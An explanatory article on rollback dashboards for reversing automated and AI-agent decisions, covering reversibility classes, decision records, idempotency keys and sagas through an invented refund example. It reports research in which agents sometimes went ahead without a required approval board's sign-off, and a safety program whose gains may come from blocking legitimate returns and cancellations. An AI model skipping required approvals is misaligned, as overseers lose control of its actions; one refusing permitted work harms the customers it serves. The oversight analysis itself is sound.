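# Rollback Dashboards for Automated Decisions Made Without Case-by-Case Approval

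## What is a rollback dashboard, and why use one instead of approving each decision?

A rollback dashboard is a screen where an operator can inspect decisions that an automated system has already carried out and reverse the wrong ones, singly or in bulk. It is used with an automated decision flow, in which software or an AI agent decides cases and carries out the decisions without a person approving each one. (An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a database, a payment service or e-mail.) The usual alternative is prior approval, where a person must accept a specific decision before it takes effect, which is meant to prevent wrong decisions. With a rollback dashboard, wrong decisions can take effect, and someone must find them in time and have a way to undo them.

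Take an invented online retailer whose flow grants 10,000 refunds a day, averaging $40. One percent are wrong: the money goes to customers who should not have had it under the store's own policy. On an ordinary day the store therefore pays out $400,000, of which about $4,000 goes on 100 wrong refunds. Suppose, to keep things simple, that all hundred have one cause, which is that the flow accepts a printed return label as proof that the parcel came back. The control then works as a cycle:

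1. The flow reads a customer's request, the order and the store's policy, and decides to pay.
2. It writes a decision record: the inputs, the version of the rule or model, the action, the affected items, their earlier state and the method of reversal.
3. It carries the decision out, and the payment service sends the money.
4. People and programs watch what follows. The warehouse logs parcels as they arrive, and staff check a sample of cases.
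5. Somebody finds an error. At the end of the third day a clerk notices refunds for parcels that never reached the warehouse. Those three days are the detection lag, the time between a wrong decision and its discovery.
6. The operator stops the flow, or at least the part of it that handles posted returns. The exposure, meaning the wrong decisions that took effect before the stop, is 300 refunds or $12,000.
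7. The operator searches the records for every refund that rested on a label alone, cancels the payments still in progress and asks the other customers for the money back.
8. Engineers correct the rule, and the flow starts again.

The order of the steps matters in two places. If the operator starts reversing refunds before stopping the flow, new wrong refunds arrive while the old ones are being reversed. The record also has to be made before the action, since the earlier state may be gone afterwards. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which classifies agent actions by how far anyone can reverse them, says exact restoration is possible only if the full earlier state is in an accessible version history or in a copy made before execution. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly wants teams to decide, among other things, whether the agent should repair its own damage or whether the repair should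 happen outside it. A rollback dashboard gives the repair to an operator, in the seventh step.

### Three operations called rollback

"Rollback dashboard" is a descriptive name with no standard definition, and similar things go by other names. The data-protection company Rubrik sells Agent Rewind, which, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Rubrik Hits 'Undo' on AI Agent Mistakes* (2025), tracks and audits the actions of AI agents and lets a company roll them back. Microsoft's *Pattern 9C*, a guideline for interface designers titled "Undo automated actions," covers a narrower case, in which a program has changed something a user entered and the user wants the original back. *What Is AI Rollback?*, a page by another vendor, Veeam, describes AI rollback in terms closer to a promise than a definition, as reversing what an AI system did to data and systems without undoing the valid work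 around it.

The loose use of "rollback" itself causes more trouble, because engineers apply the word to three different operations.

One is returning to an earlier version of the rules or the model. DigitalOcean's *How to Rollback to a Previous Version of Agents* explains how to do this for the company's hosted agents. A customer whose current version has problems can go back to an older one if that version's knowledge bases and guardrails still exist. At the retailer, this would restore last month's refund rule for future refunds, but it would not recover the 300 refunds already paid by mistake.

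Another is restoring the agent's own memory, as the rewind feature in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) does. After a rewind, the log still holds the discarded requests, but the model no longer receives them. The rewind doesn't undo changes the agent made to outside systems, so the developer has to restore those. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) formally divides an agent's state into an epistemic part (its context, beliefs and collected information), which a developer can always return to an earlier point, and a world part, where only some actions can be reversed.

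The remaining operation is reversing decisions already made, which in this example means getting the $12,000 back. Only this operation undoes effects on the world, and "rollback" refers to it from here on unless otherwise noted.

Rewinding an agent's memory does not reverse its actions in the world, and confusing the two can make matters worse. Suppose the retailer's agent pays a refund at ten o'clock, and an operator then rewinds its memory by five minutes to clear up a muddled exchange. The agent finds an open request and no record of a payment, so it pays again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory and state, lists such duplicate side effects among the known failures and attributes them to systems that replay outside actions after a restart instead of compensating for them.

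Some products offer two of the operations side by side. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a rewind menu that lets the user pick an earlier point and restore the conversation, the code or both. Restoring only the conversation leaves every changed file as it is. Restoring the code reverses changes outside the agent's memory, but not all of them. According to Anthropic's documentation, it covers edits made with the agent's file-editing tools but misses files that the agent changed through shell commands. A user who restores both may reasonably think everything has been undone, even if a shell command has permanently deleted something.

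### From databases to agents

The idea of rollback began in databases. A database groups changes into transactions, and if any step in a transaction fails, the database undoes the earlier steps. This works badly for processes that run for hours or days, because the data can't stay locked for that long. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long process into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the compensating actions for the completed steps run in reverse order. Software teams separately began keeping the previous release so they could restore it when a new one caused problems. This is rollback in the version sense, and it does not repair data that the bad release has already corrupted.

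Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, addressed that gap by building an e-mail store with an undo function for its administrators. At the time, operator error caused an estimated 20% to 50% of system outages. An administrator who had set up a spam filter wrongly could restore a backup, but would then lose all the mail that had arrived since. Their tool instead rewinds the whole system, lets the administrator make repairs, and replays the logged deliveries and mailbox actions on the repaired system. The corrected filter may then remove a message that its recipient has already read. The tool can compensate for the inconsistency, perhaps with an explanation, but logging cannot reverse what the recipient has learned from the message.

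Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) brought the idea to AI agents in *GOEX*, which describes a runtime, a program that executes the actions an AI model proposes. In "pre-facto validation" a person examines a proposed action before it runs, and in "post-facto validation" the person examines the outcome afterwards. They argued that the later check is often much easier because proposed actions are usually written as code, which is hard to read. To make checking afterwards tolerable, they added an undo function and, for actions that can't be undone, limits on what the agent can access.

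The argument fits the refund example fairly well. A clerk reviewing a refund request sees little more than a printed label. A week later, the company can check whether the parcel has reached the warehouse. That evidence did not exist at the time of the decision, so a more careful review could not have found it. But a later check helps only if someone observes the outcome. If a customer returns a worn coat as unworn and nobody opens the box, the company won't learn that the coat was worn, however long it waits.

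Patil and colleagues did not claim that checking afterwards is always better. They thought that checking the process might be preferable for an audit report, and they called their own advocacy "somewhat philosophical". Their running example also fits the proposal poorly, because when an assistant sends a sensitive e-mail to the wrong person, the mistake is easy to judge but too late to reverse.

Later systems used more techniques from databases. *POLAR* (2026) describes two, SagaLLM and STRATUS. SagaLLM generates compensating actions while it plans a task and runs them in reverse if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of its executed actions, and a separate undo agent reverts them when a measure of severity gets worse. Both react to problems the system can detect while it is running, but a wrong refund looks like a success because the request closes, the payment goes through and the customer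 is happy. Somebody has to review finished decisions to catch that kind of error, and research has so far given this little support. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* coded, only 27 expose any rollback mechanism.

### Why not approve each decision?

The simplest reason to use a rollback dashboard instead of approving each decision is volume. If a clerk spends one minute on each refund, 10,000 refunds a day take about 167 hours of work, or 21 clerks on eight-hour shifts. At any wage above $24 an hour, the clerks cost more than the $4,000 a day they could save by catching every error. Customers would also have to wait for a clerk instead of getting their money in seconds. A dashboard needs staff too, but far fewer if they mainly review suspicious cases and samples. Approving each decision can be worth the expense where a wrong one costs $40,000 instead of $40.

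Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that when a system is too fast or involving people is too expensive, limits set in advance may be the only workable form of control. They use "control" only for measures that act before or during operation to prevent failures, and they class reviewing and patching wrong decisions afterwards as remedial oversight. A rollback dashboard provides both, since its stop button prevents further errors and its reversal function repairs old ones. Manheim and Homewood add that searching logs for past errors works only if the procedure can identify what happened.

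The volume of agent work is also growing. In a study of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic found that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. The best evidence on how users respond to this activity is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch to full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

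Interruptions also rose with experience, which suggests that users weren't simply getting careless. Users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and more experienced users did so in around 9%. Anthropic's explanation for both trends is that beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On the company's programming interface, where outside developers build their own agents, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. This may be partly because approving every step gets less practical as the number of steps grows.

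This is decent evidence that people move away from prior approval when they have the choice, but weaker evidence about safety. Approval is the default setting, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from users finally changing it. People who never came to trust the agent may have quit long before their 750th session. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions anyway. Not every interruption is a caught mistake, either. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study did not count the errors that users missed. It also covers only one company's models, and its session data come overwhelmingly from software work, where users can run the program and see whether it works.

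Anthropic nevertheless concludes that rules requiring human approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells the agents in question, so it has an interest in the answer. Its *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) also reports that users sometimes tune out repeated approval requests. Anthropic's remedy is Claude Code's Plan Mode, in which the user reviews, edits and approves a whole plan before anything happens, instead of approving each action, and can still intervene later. At the retailer, the nearest equivalent would be a manager who signs off the refund policy once. That manager might well approve a sensible policy and never learn that the flow treats a printed label as a returned parcel.

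A programmer who turns on auto-approval is also in an easier position than the retailer. The programmer usually watches one agent work and can often recover earlier files from version control. No one watches the retailer's agent issue 10,000 refunds. By the time a person looks at a refund, the money has been sent, and they can interrupt only later refunds.

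## Which automated decisions can be reversed?

The retailer can stop a pending payment more easily than it can recover one already sent, and it cannot make a customer's data private again once a stranger has read it. Waghmare and Sufi sort agent actions by reversibility into five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible), and suggest how much autonomy an agent should have in each. Each class applies to a single tool call, such as a database query or an e-mail, on the assumption that the call does what the agent asked for.

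| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Reading rows from a database | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the earlier state | Saving a new version of a project in Git, a version-control program | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost, that leads to an acceptable equivalent | Creating a database table, which someone can delete again | Ask first, or draw on a budget approved in advance |
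| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing a browser tab that may hold an unsaved draft | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No method exists | Sending a message to an outsider | Never act alone |

A person may still authorize an R4 action. The software that Waghmare and Sufi tested is simpler than their table. It requests approval for everything from R2 up and leaves R0 and R1 to the agent's existing permissions. The R2 row matters most for the retailer because paying a refund is compensable at best. A flow that pays 10,000 refunds a day without case-by-case approval would therefore need a budget that somebody approved in advance, say $400,000 a day.

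A call with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and an unclassified tool normally counts as R4. A rule can lower the class for a narrow, harmless form of a call, but such rules are easy to get wrong. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

An action is restorable only if it meets three conditions:

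- The earlier state is on record in full.
- Whoever does the restoring already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A complete log of old values meets the first condition and may meet neither of the others.

Because of the condition about authority, the same action can belong to different classes depending on who tries to reverse it. Suppose the retailer's agent can close a customer's account but can't reopen it. The closure is hard for the agent to recover from, but an operator with wider rights might be able to reopen the account with one click. A dashboard can therefore make some decisions more reversible by sending the reversal to someone with more authority.

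Whether a study labels an action irreversible can also depend on whose tools it considers. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models on simulated business databases and counted the damage they did. Khurdi labels the deletion of a service-agreement record irreversible because the agents' tools can't restore it, but a database administrator could probably restore it from the previous night's backup.

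Khurdi also describes a problem that the three conditions miss. In one task, an agent must wait for a Change Advisory Board to approve a change to an IT system. Every model family tested sometimes went ahead without approval, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 5 of 32 runs. The database field is easy to reset, and Khurdi lists the tool as reversible, but still calls the damage irreversible because resetting the field can't supply an approval that the board never gave. This stretches the word, since no past event can be undone in that sense. But it is a fair warning to dashboard designers, because if an operator restores the field and the case then disappears from the screen, the company may never learn that an agent ignored its approval procedure.

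### Four decisions at the retailer

The easiest decision to reverse is a wrong refund that the flow has approved but the payment service has not yet sent. The operator cancels it and the money never moves, so the decision is restorable (R1). However, the customer may already have received an automatic message that the money is on its way. Waghmare and Sufi ignore such incidental notifications when they classify a decision, but concede that a reviewer who counted them might choose a higher class. Card payments have a similar early stage, when the customer's funds are only on hold. Salesforce's *Payment Authorization Reversal Service* describes the transaction that releases the hold.

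Once a refund has been paid, exact restoration is impossible because an outsider has received the money. If the retailer's terms let it charge the customer's card again at a known cost, the refund is compensable (R2). If the retailer can only write to each customer and ask for the money back, the refund is hard to recover (R3).

Other scales classify payments differently. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which covers agents that operate ordinary screens, lists completed financial settlements as irreversible. Zhai and colleagues call an action irreversible if no compensation exists or if it costs too much, so a $40 refund might count as irreversible if recovering it takes $50 of staff time. By contrast, the sample code for *revoco*, a control program for agents published on GitHub, lets a bot pay invoices under the comment "only do things we can take back". Canada's rules for automated government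 decisions also include a reversibility scale.

The disagreement is only partly about terminology. A regular supplier who is overpaid can deduct the excess from the next invoice, but a one-time customer may have closed the card. Both payments use the same tool, so a dashboard needs to classify each decision separately rather than give the whole tool one class.

A wrong refusal can do harm even though the retailer still has the money and can pay later. The customer has seen the refusal and may have acted on it, perhaps by borrowing money or giving up on the store. Paying late, with something extra for the delay, is compensation (R2) at best. The five classes also fit refusals badly, since they describe tool calls and a system may refuse simply by not making one. Software that screens tool calls for irreversible actions might therefore never examine the refusal.

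An e-mail that discloses one customer's data to another is irreversible (R4). Waghmare and Sufi don't let a company lower the class of a disclosure, whatever backups it has. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a description of an undo function should include its consequences as well as its commands, because canceling a tool call does not remove data that someone has already copied.

Some e-mail errors are less serious. *Task-State Governance* treats an erroneous notification as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a cancellation message. That seems right for an e-mail that wrongly tells a customer a refund was refused. Waghmare and Sufi would put both this e-mail and the earlier one in R4, because each deliberately delivers content to an outsider. That classification is a sensible default before sending, but it is less helpful afterwards, when an operator needs to know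 whether a correction is worth sending.

### When the undo window closes

The undo window is the time during which an operator can reverse a decision. When it closes, the decision moves to a worse class. A wrong refund goes from R1 to R2 when the payment service sends the money. It might then go to R3 when the customer's card expires and the retailer can no longer charge it.

An operator has to compare the window with the detection lag. Suppose the payment service holds each refund for 24 hours before sending it, and the clerk discovers the label problem at the end of the third day. The operator can still cancel the 100 wrong refunds from that day, worth $4,000, but the other 200, worth $8,000, have already been sent. With a 72-hour hold, the operator could have cancelled all 300, but every honest customer would have waited three days for the money.

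One decision can also have several windows. The retailer might have 24 hours to cancel a payment, 30 seconds to hold back the e-mail announcing it, and a month to restore the order record before its backup expires. A single countdown labeled "undo" would mislead the operator about at least two of them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* likewise warns that cancellation windows, message retraction and snapshots solve different problems.

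Waghmare and Sufi's records have an optional field for the undo window. Zhai and colleagues give each task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1, which they say depends on the available tools and is known before the task starts. The ratio may help someone plan a task, but an operator can't use it on Thursday to find out which of Monday's refunds can still be canceled.

### The registry of 536 tools

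Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 existing tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are irreversible and only 24% are restorable or compensable.

These figures are deliberately pessimistic about what a rollback dashboard could reverse, because each tool is classed by the broadest effect it can have. For example, the tool that runs database updates is in R4, although a saved copy of the old values was enough to restore a row in Waghmare and Sufi's own recovery experiments.

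MCP has its own labels, which developers can use to mark a tool as read-only, destructive or "open-world", meaning that it deals with outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their classes and compared the results with their registry. The two differed for 118 of the 481 tools with comparable labels. The MCP labels were more cautious than the registry in 85 cases and less cautious in 33.

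Some of this mismatch was unavoidable because no combination of MCP labels translates to "compensable", so all 13 comparable R2 tools had to differ. The ten R4 tools labelled read-only are more worrying. If approval were required from R2 up, an agent relying on the labels would use 20 tools without the approval required under the registry. If the registry is right, the agent would also ask unnecessarily about 41 others.

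Ratings of the tools may not always be reliable. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI model had proposed, and left two unrated. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched those in the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower.

The overall match rate was 51%, but it varied widely by class. At the two ends of the scale (R0 and R4), 58 of 68 ratings matched, compared with only 17 of 80 in the middle three classes. Of the 31 tools listed in the registry as restorable, just one kept that class, while 15 moved to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so it overrepresents the difficult middle, and reweighting it to match the registry gives a match rate of about 74%. But a rollback dashboard depends on the middle classes, because only they contain actions that may need to be undone and can be.

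Waghmare and Sufi trace the differences partly to assumptions about who might have seen a change and who can carry out the recovery. Both depend on the company using the tool, and the tool's description rarely covers them.

All of these are draft judgments by the scale's inventors, who had AI help with both the registry and the review. No independent person has rated the tools. The judgments can't show how often deployed agents do irreversible things, or which class is correct for a disputed tool. They do support the conclusion that a tool's name and labels aren't enough to determine whether its actions can be undone. A company has to test restoration in its own systems before calling an action restorable.

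### Shares of tools, calls and harm

In a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its programming interface, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. The share is much higher when counting tools instead of calls: 21.5% of the tools in the registry are irreversible.

The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. An agent may read files and edit code hundreds of times for each message it sends, so a type of tool can be a large share of a catalog but a tiny share of calls. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample, and repeated file edits are overrepresented.

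The estimate has other weaknesses. Anthropic's model Claude classified each call without seeing the longer sequence it belonged to, so it could label a file edit reversible even if the next step published the file. It also could not separate real actions from tests. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have since taken on more work outside programming. The 0.8% is a reasonable estimate for one company's traffic at the time, but it is a poor guide to a refund flow.

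The risky share of tools can be larger when weighted by use. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) classified 177,436 public MCP tools by what they let an agent do. Tools that change something outside the agent made up 36% of all tools but 65% of downloads. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, since one installation may lead to a single call or a million. Many of the tools that act outside the agent make changes that are easy to reverse, such as file edits.

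Harm is a third quantity, as some invented figures for the retailer show. Suppose its agent has ten tools, and the only irreversible one sends free-text e-mails. The agent makes 25 calls for each of 10,000 requests a day, or 250,000 in all, and 2,000 of them are such e-mails. One e-mail in 1,000 discloses another customer's data, and each disclosure costs the company $5,000. The 100 wrong refunds cost $4,000 a day, of which the company recovers $3,000. E-mail is then:

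- 10% of the tools,
- 0.8% of the calls, and
- 91% of the loss ($10,000 out of $11,000).

A low share of irreversible calls is therefore weak evidence of safety. To estimate the harm, the retailer also has to know how often each kind of call goes wrong and how much of the loss remains after recovery. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes weighting actions by this remaining loss. A simple count would treat a canceled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract as one action each, even though they leave very different losses. Counting them equally is unsafe if it understates the loss from the contract, and treating all of them like the contract would block too much useful work. But someone has to estimate the remaining loss for each kind of action, and for a disclosure the estimate may be little better than a guess.

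### Searching for a way back before acting

A company could also have software look for a recovery path before each action. *POLAR* does this for agents that serve customers. When the agent proposes a call that would change something, the program first reconstructs the current state from the database and the calls made so far. It then searches a hand-written catalog for steps that would undo the call, and scores each step:

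- A step that exactly reverses the action gets the score *w*, the catalog author's confidence in the entry, which is at most 1.
- If the action is reversible only while some condition holds, the score is *w* while it holds and 0 afterwards. In effect, this is an undo window defined by a condition instead of a clock.
- A step that compensates at a loss gets *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* is a number below 1 set in advance for costs such as a cancellation fee.
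- An action that uses up something irreplaceable, or has an effect on the outside world such as a sent message, gets 0.

The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. In the tests, the program blocked any call that scored below 0.80. For example, if the author's confidence is 0.95 and the loss is 0.10, the score is 0.855 and the call goes ahead. If the loss is 0.20, the score is 0.76 and the program blocks the call.

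The researchers tested this on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, using six fairly small or mid-sized models. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and business and scored the agents' task completion from 0 to 1. Average scores improved in eight of the 18 combinations. On the airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points, while the two that had scored highest without the program got worse. On the retail tasks, five of the six models got worse, including gpt-oss-120B, which fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

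At the retailer, the program most often blocked returns, exchanges and order cancellations, because they have effects outside the system. Customers legitimately ask for all three, so a store that refuses every action it can't reverse will have trouble serving them.

The airline gains may not come from the search for recovery paths either. A separate test with one model allowed only exact reversals. The airline catalog contains none, so the program refused nearly every change. The model's score still rose by 0.087, about as much as the 0.080 it gained with the full catalog, so the gains may have come from refusing more often. The threshold also matters a great deal. Among logged airline decisions for which the search had found candidate paths, 37% had one that met the 0.80 threshold, but only 18% had one that would have met a threshold of 0.85.

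These scores don't measure harm prevented, because nobody labeled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless. *POLAR* also has an advisory mode, which logs its verdict and lets the call go ahead. This would suit a rollback dashboard better than a veto, because the dashboard could add the proposed recovery path to the decision record before the action runs. However, the researchers have no reliable results for that mode, and they did not check whether the proposed recovery sequences would work.

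## How is a decision reversed, and what happens to work done since?

If nothing has changed since a decision, an operator can reverse it by restoring the old values and closing the case. Otherwise, a careless reversal can destroy later work, meaning legitimate changes made after the wrong decision. For example, the retailer's clerk discovers Monday's wrong refunds on Wednesday evening, after customers have placed new orders, warehouse staff have moved stock and colleagues have edited some of the same accounts.

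Take a single refund. At ten on Monday morning a customer asks for $40 back for a sweater and uploads a printed return label. The flow does four things:

1. It pays the customer $40.
2. It raises the stock count for the sweater from 12 to 13.
3. It takes back the 40 loyalty points the customer earned on the purchase, which lowers the balance from 300 to 260.
4. It sends an e-mail confirming the refund.

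The sweater never reaches the warehouse. By Wednesday evening the store has sold five others, so the stock count is 8, and the customer has spent 200 points, leaving 60. If the operator now restores Monday's values, the stock count returns to 12, which includes five sweaters the store has already shipped, and the customer gets back 200 points they have already spent. The correct figures are 7 sweaters and 100 points.

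### What the decision record contains

To arrive at those figures, the operator needs to know exactly what the flow changed. A full decision record for this refund might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Use in a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision number and time | D-5120, Monday 10:00 | Picks out this decision among later ones |
| Inputs | Request, order, image of the label | Helps find other decisions with the same flaw |
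| Version of rule and model | Refund rule 14 | Same |
| Actions and affected items | Payment, stock count, points account, e-mail | Lists what may need reversing |
| Request number for each action | D-5120-pay, D-5120-stock and so on | Prevents repeats |
| Earlier state | 12 sweaters, 300 points | Gives the values to restore |
| State after the action | 13 sweaters, 260 points | Reveals whether anything has changed since |
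| Outcome of each action | Payment confirmed at 10:01 | Separates completed actions from failed or unknown ones |
| Method of reversal | Charge $40, subtract 1 sweater, add 40 points, send a correction | Tells the software what to run |
| Dependencies | The e-mail reports the payment | Sets the order of reversal |
| Undo window | One for each action | Rules out methods that no longer work |

An operator who knows only that a count was 12 before the flow acted and is 8 now can't tell how much of the difference the flow caused. A record of the state right after the action would show this, but designers can easily forget to include it because a reversal seems to need only the earlier state.

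Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, describe a similar record for AI agents that plan tasks together. It covers inputs, outputs, completion status, dependencies and whatever a compensation needs to run. It also keeps the model's reasoning and the alternatives it considered, which have no equivalent in ordinary workflow software. These may help an operator understand a strange decision, but inputs and version numbers are a safer basis for finding similar ones, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

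The software has to save the earlier state before the action runs because the action may overwrite it. If the software saved it afterward, a crash between the two steps would also leave a changed account and no record of what it looked like before. Waghmare and Sufi therefore count a file edit as restorable from a saved copy only once the software has confirmed that the copy exists. In their file tests, the program withheld the edit whenever the copy was unavailable.

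Saving too early also causes trouble. Waghmare and Sufi typed several edits into a web form that stored only the first, then closed the tab and reopened the page. Chromium, Firefox and Safari all restored only the first edit. The retailer could have the same problem within a second. Suppose the flow reads a stock count of 12, a customer buys a sweater, and the flow then adds one for a supposed return. The record would show 12 as the count before the flow's change, when it was really 11.

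*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap for databases. Its program sits between the agent and the database and turns each command that changes data into three. The first copies the rows the command will affect, the second is the agent's original command, and the third records which rows it affected. The database runs all three as one transaction, so either all of them take effect or none does, and nobody can change the rows in between. This works only where the retailer controls the data. The retailer can't include a bank's ledger in its own transaction, so for the payment it has to keep the bank's reference number instead.

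### The steps of a reversal

Once the flow has stopped, the operator and the software can reverse its decisions in six steps:

1. **Select the decisions.** The operator searches for refunds that rested on a label alone and have no matching warehouse receipt. Without the condition about receipts, the search would also catch honest customers whose parcels did arrive. Parcels that may still be in the post call for a few days' wait.
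2. **Check the current state.** The software compares each affected item with its recorded state after the action. The stock count should be 13 if nobody has touched it. It is 8, so there is later work to protect.
3. **Put dependent actions in order.** Some later events rest on the wrong decision. If the store had sold all 13 sweaters, one customer would have a confirmed order for a sweater that doesn't exist. That order was legitimate, but the store can't ship it, and lowering the stock count won't tell the customer so.
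4. **Restore or compensate, starting with the last action.** If an item hasn't changed, the software can write the old value back. If it has, a count or balance can usually take a correcting amount, such as one sweater less. A changed piece of text usually needs a merge or a person.
5. **Verify.** The software reads the items again to see whether the error has gone and the later work is still there.
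6. **Record the result.** The reversal gets its own entry, and the original entry stays. If the missing parcel turns up on Friday, the operator will have to reverse the reversal.

Chang and Geng handle the third step with a graph. Each link joins two operations and specifies the condition under which one depends on the other. When an operation fails, the software follows the links to find everything that depends on it. But the graph can contain only recorded dependencies. If a purchasing manager glanced at the stock count and decided not to reorder, that decision won't be in the graph.

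In a bulk reversal, minutes may pass between checking an item for conflicts and reversing it, and the item can change in that time even if the dashboard's preview showed no conflict. For data in a database, a conditional command avoids this problem. For example, the command might set a count back to 12 only if it is still 13, with the database checking and writing in a single operation. If the count is now 8, the database leaves it unchanged and the operator sees a conflict.

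Subtracting one sweater doesn't need that condition, because it gives the right answer whatever the other staff have done, but it does have to happen exactly once.

### Repeated requests and unknown outcomes

Repeating a payment costs more than repeating a subtraction. Suppose the retailer sends its payment service an instruction to refund $40, and the connection breaks before a reply arrives. If the instruction never reached the service, the retailer has to send it again. But if the service paid and only the reply was lost, sending it again would cost another $40.

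The usual protection is a unique request number, which programmers call an idempotency key. It works like this:

1. The retailer creates the number D-5120-pay and saves it in the decision record before it first contacts the payment service.
2. It sends the number along with the instruction.
3. The service pays and stores the number together with the result.
4. If the same number arrives again, the service returns the stored result without paying a second time.

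The retailer can then repeat the instruction as often as it likes. The protection fails if the retailer creates a new number for each attempt, or if the service has deleted the old number by the time the retry arrives. The reversal also needs its own number, such as D-5120-recover. Otherwise, two operators who both press the button could charge the customer twice.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an AI agent retries a request, the model generates it anew, and the wording may differ. If the software computes the number from the text of the request, "refund for returned sweater" and "sweater return, refund" produce two numbers and possibly two payments. Ordinary software should therefore assign one number to each decision. A rollback can cause the same problem on a larger scale, because an agent restored to an earlier checkpoint may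 repeat actions it has already completed.

If the retailer can't find out at once whether the payment went through, it should record the outcome as unknown, and neither pay again under a new number nor start a reversal. If the service never paid, a reversal would charge the customer $40 for a refund they didn't receive. The software can query the service about D-5120-pay and wait for the next bank statement. If neither settles the matter by a deadline, it can pass the case to a person.

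A reply doesn't always show whether a payment went through. "Request accepted" may mean only that the payment is in a queue. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026) presents a program for testing recovery procedures, and includes this confusion among the ways a recovery can fail even when each tool on its own is safe to repeat. The program leaves a result marked as uncertain when there is no evidence of completion.

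Another failure on its list is the loss of an update that the system had already acknowledged. The retailer could cause one by sending a command to set the stock count to 12, then repeating it. This is harmless if nothing changes between the two commands, but if a customer buys a sweater in that time, the second command sets the count back to 12 and it no longer reflects the sale. A command should therefore count as safe to repeat only if it remains safe after other people have made changes.

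### Sagas and compensation

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, made the same point about other people's work with an airline. Each step of their saga is a transaction Tᵢ that commits on its own and lets other customers' transactions run before the next one starts, and Cᵢ is the transaction that compensates for it. The system guarantees one of two sequences:

- T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, in which everything succeeds, or
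- T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁, in which the process stops after step j and the compensations run in reverse.

If step Tᵢ reserves a seat, its compensating step Cᵢ cancels the reservation by subtracting one from the number of reserved seats. It can't restore the earlier number, because other passengers may have booked or canceled since. Compensation undoes the step's own effect, but may leave the database in a state it was never in before.

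The drawback is that other people can see and use the results of an unfinished saga. While the retailer's count was one too high, the website may have offered a sweater the retailer didn't have.

The refund fits the pattern, with payment as T₁, stock as T₂, points as T₃ and the e-mail as T₄. If the system crashes after raising the stock count, it can go forward by finishing the remaining steps or backward by lowering the count and recovering the payment. Sagas were designed for such interruptions, but the wrong refund wasn't interrupted. All four steps succeeded, and the saga ended at 10:01 on Monday.

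A rollback dashboard therefore needs a compensation for every step, and each one must still work days later. Garcia-Molina and Salem require none for the last step if the saga ends together with it, since nothing can fail afterwards. They also observe that an ordinary database can recover from a crash using its log alone, while a saga needs the code of its compensations, which somebody has to store safely. The retailer also has to store the right version. Suppose it raises its loyalty points from one per dollar to two on Tuesday. If the compensation recalculates the points under the new rule, the customer gets back 80 instead of the 40 that the flow took.

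On Wednesday evening the operator starts the reversal, and the compensations run in strict reverse order:

1. The software sends a correction by e-mail, saying that the store issued the refund by mistake and has charged the $40 back to the customer's card.
2. It adds 40 loyalty points, which raises the balance from 60 to 100.
3. It subtracts one sweater, which lowers the count from 8 to 7.
4. It charges the card. The bank declines, because the customer closed the card on Tuesday.

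The correction is now wrong too. Undoing steps in reverse order is a good default because later steps often build on earlier ones, but it works poorly for the e-mail. The store can't take back the Monday e-mail, so the correction is a new message about how the reversal went, and the store should send it last.

The declined charge is harder to deal with. Garcia-Molina and Salem first assume that only system failures can interrupt a compensation, and treat other failures, such as program bugs, separately. After a crash, the system can run the compensation again. But here the system is up and the program is correct, and charging the closed card again won't help. The retailer could send an invoice, deduct $40 from the customer's next refund, or write the money off if collecting it would cost more than $40. A person has to choose, so the software should hand the case over with a list of what it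 has and hasn't done.

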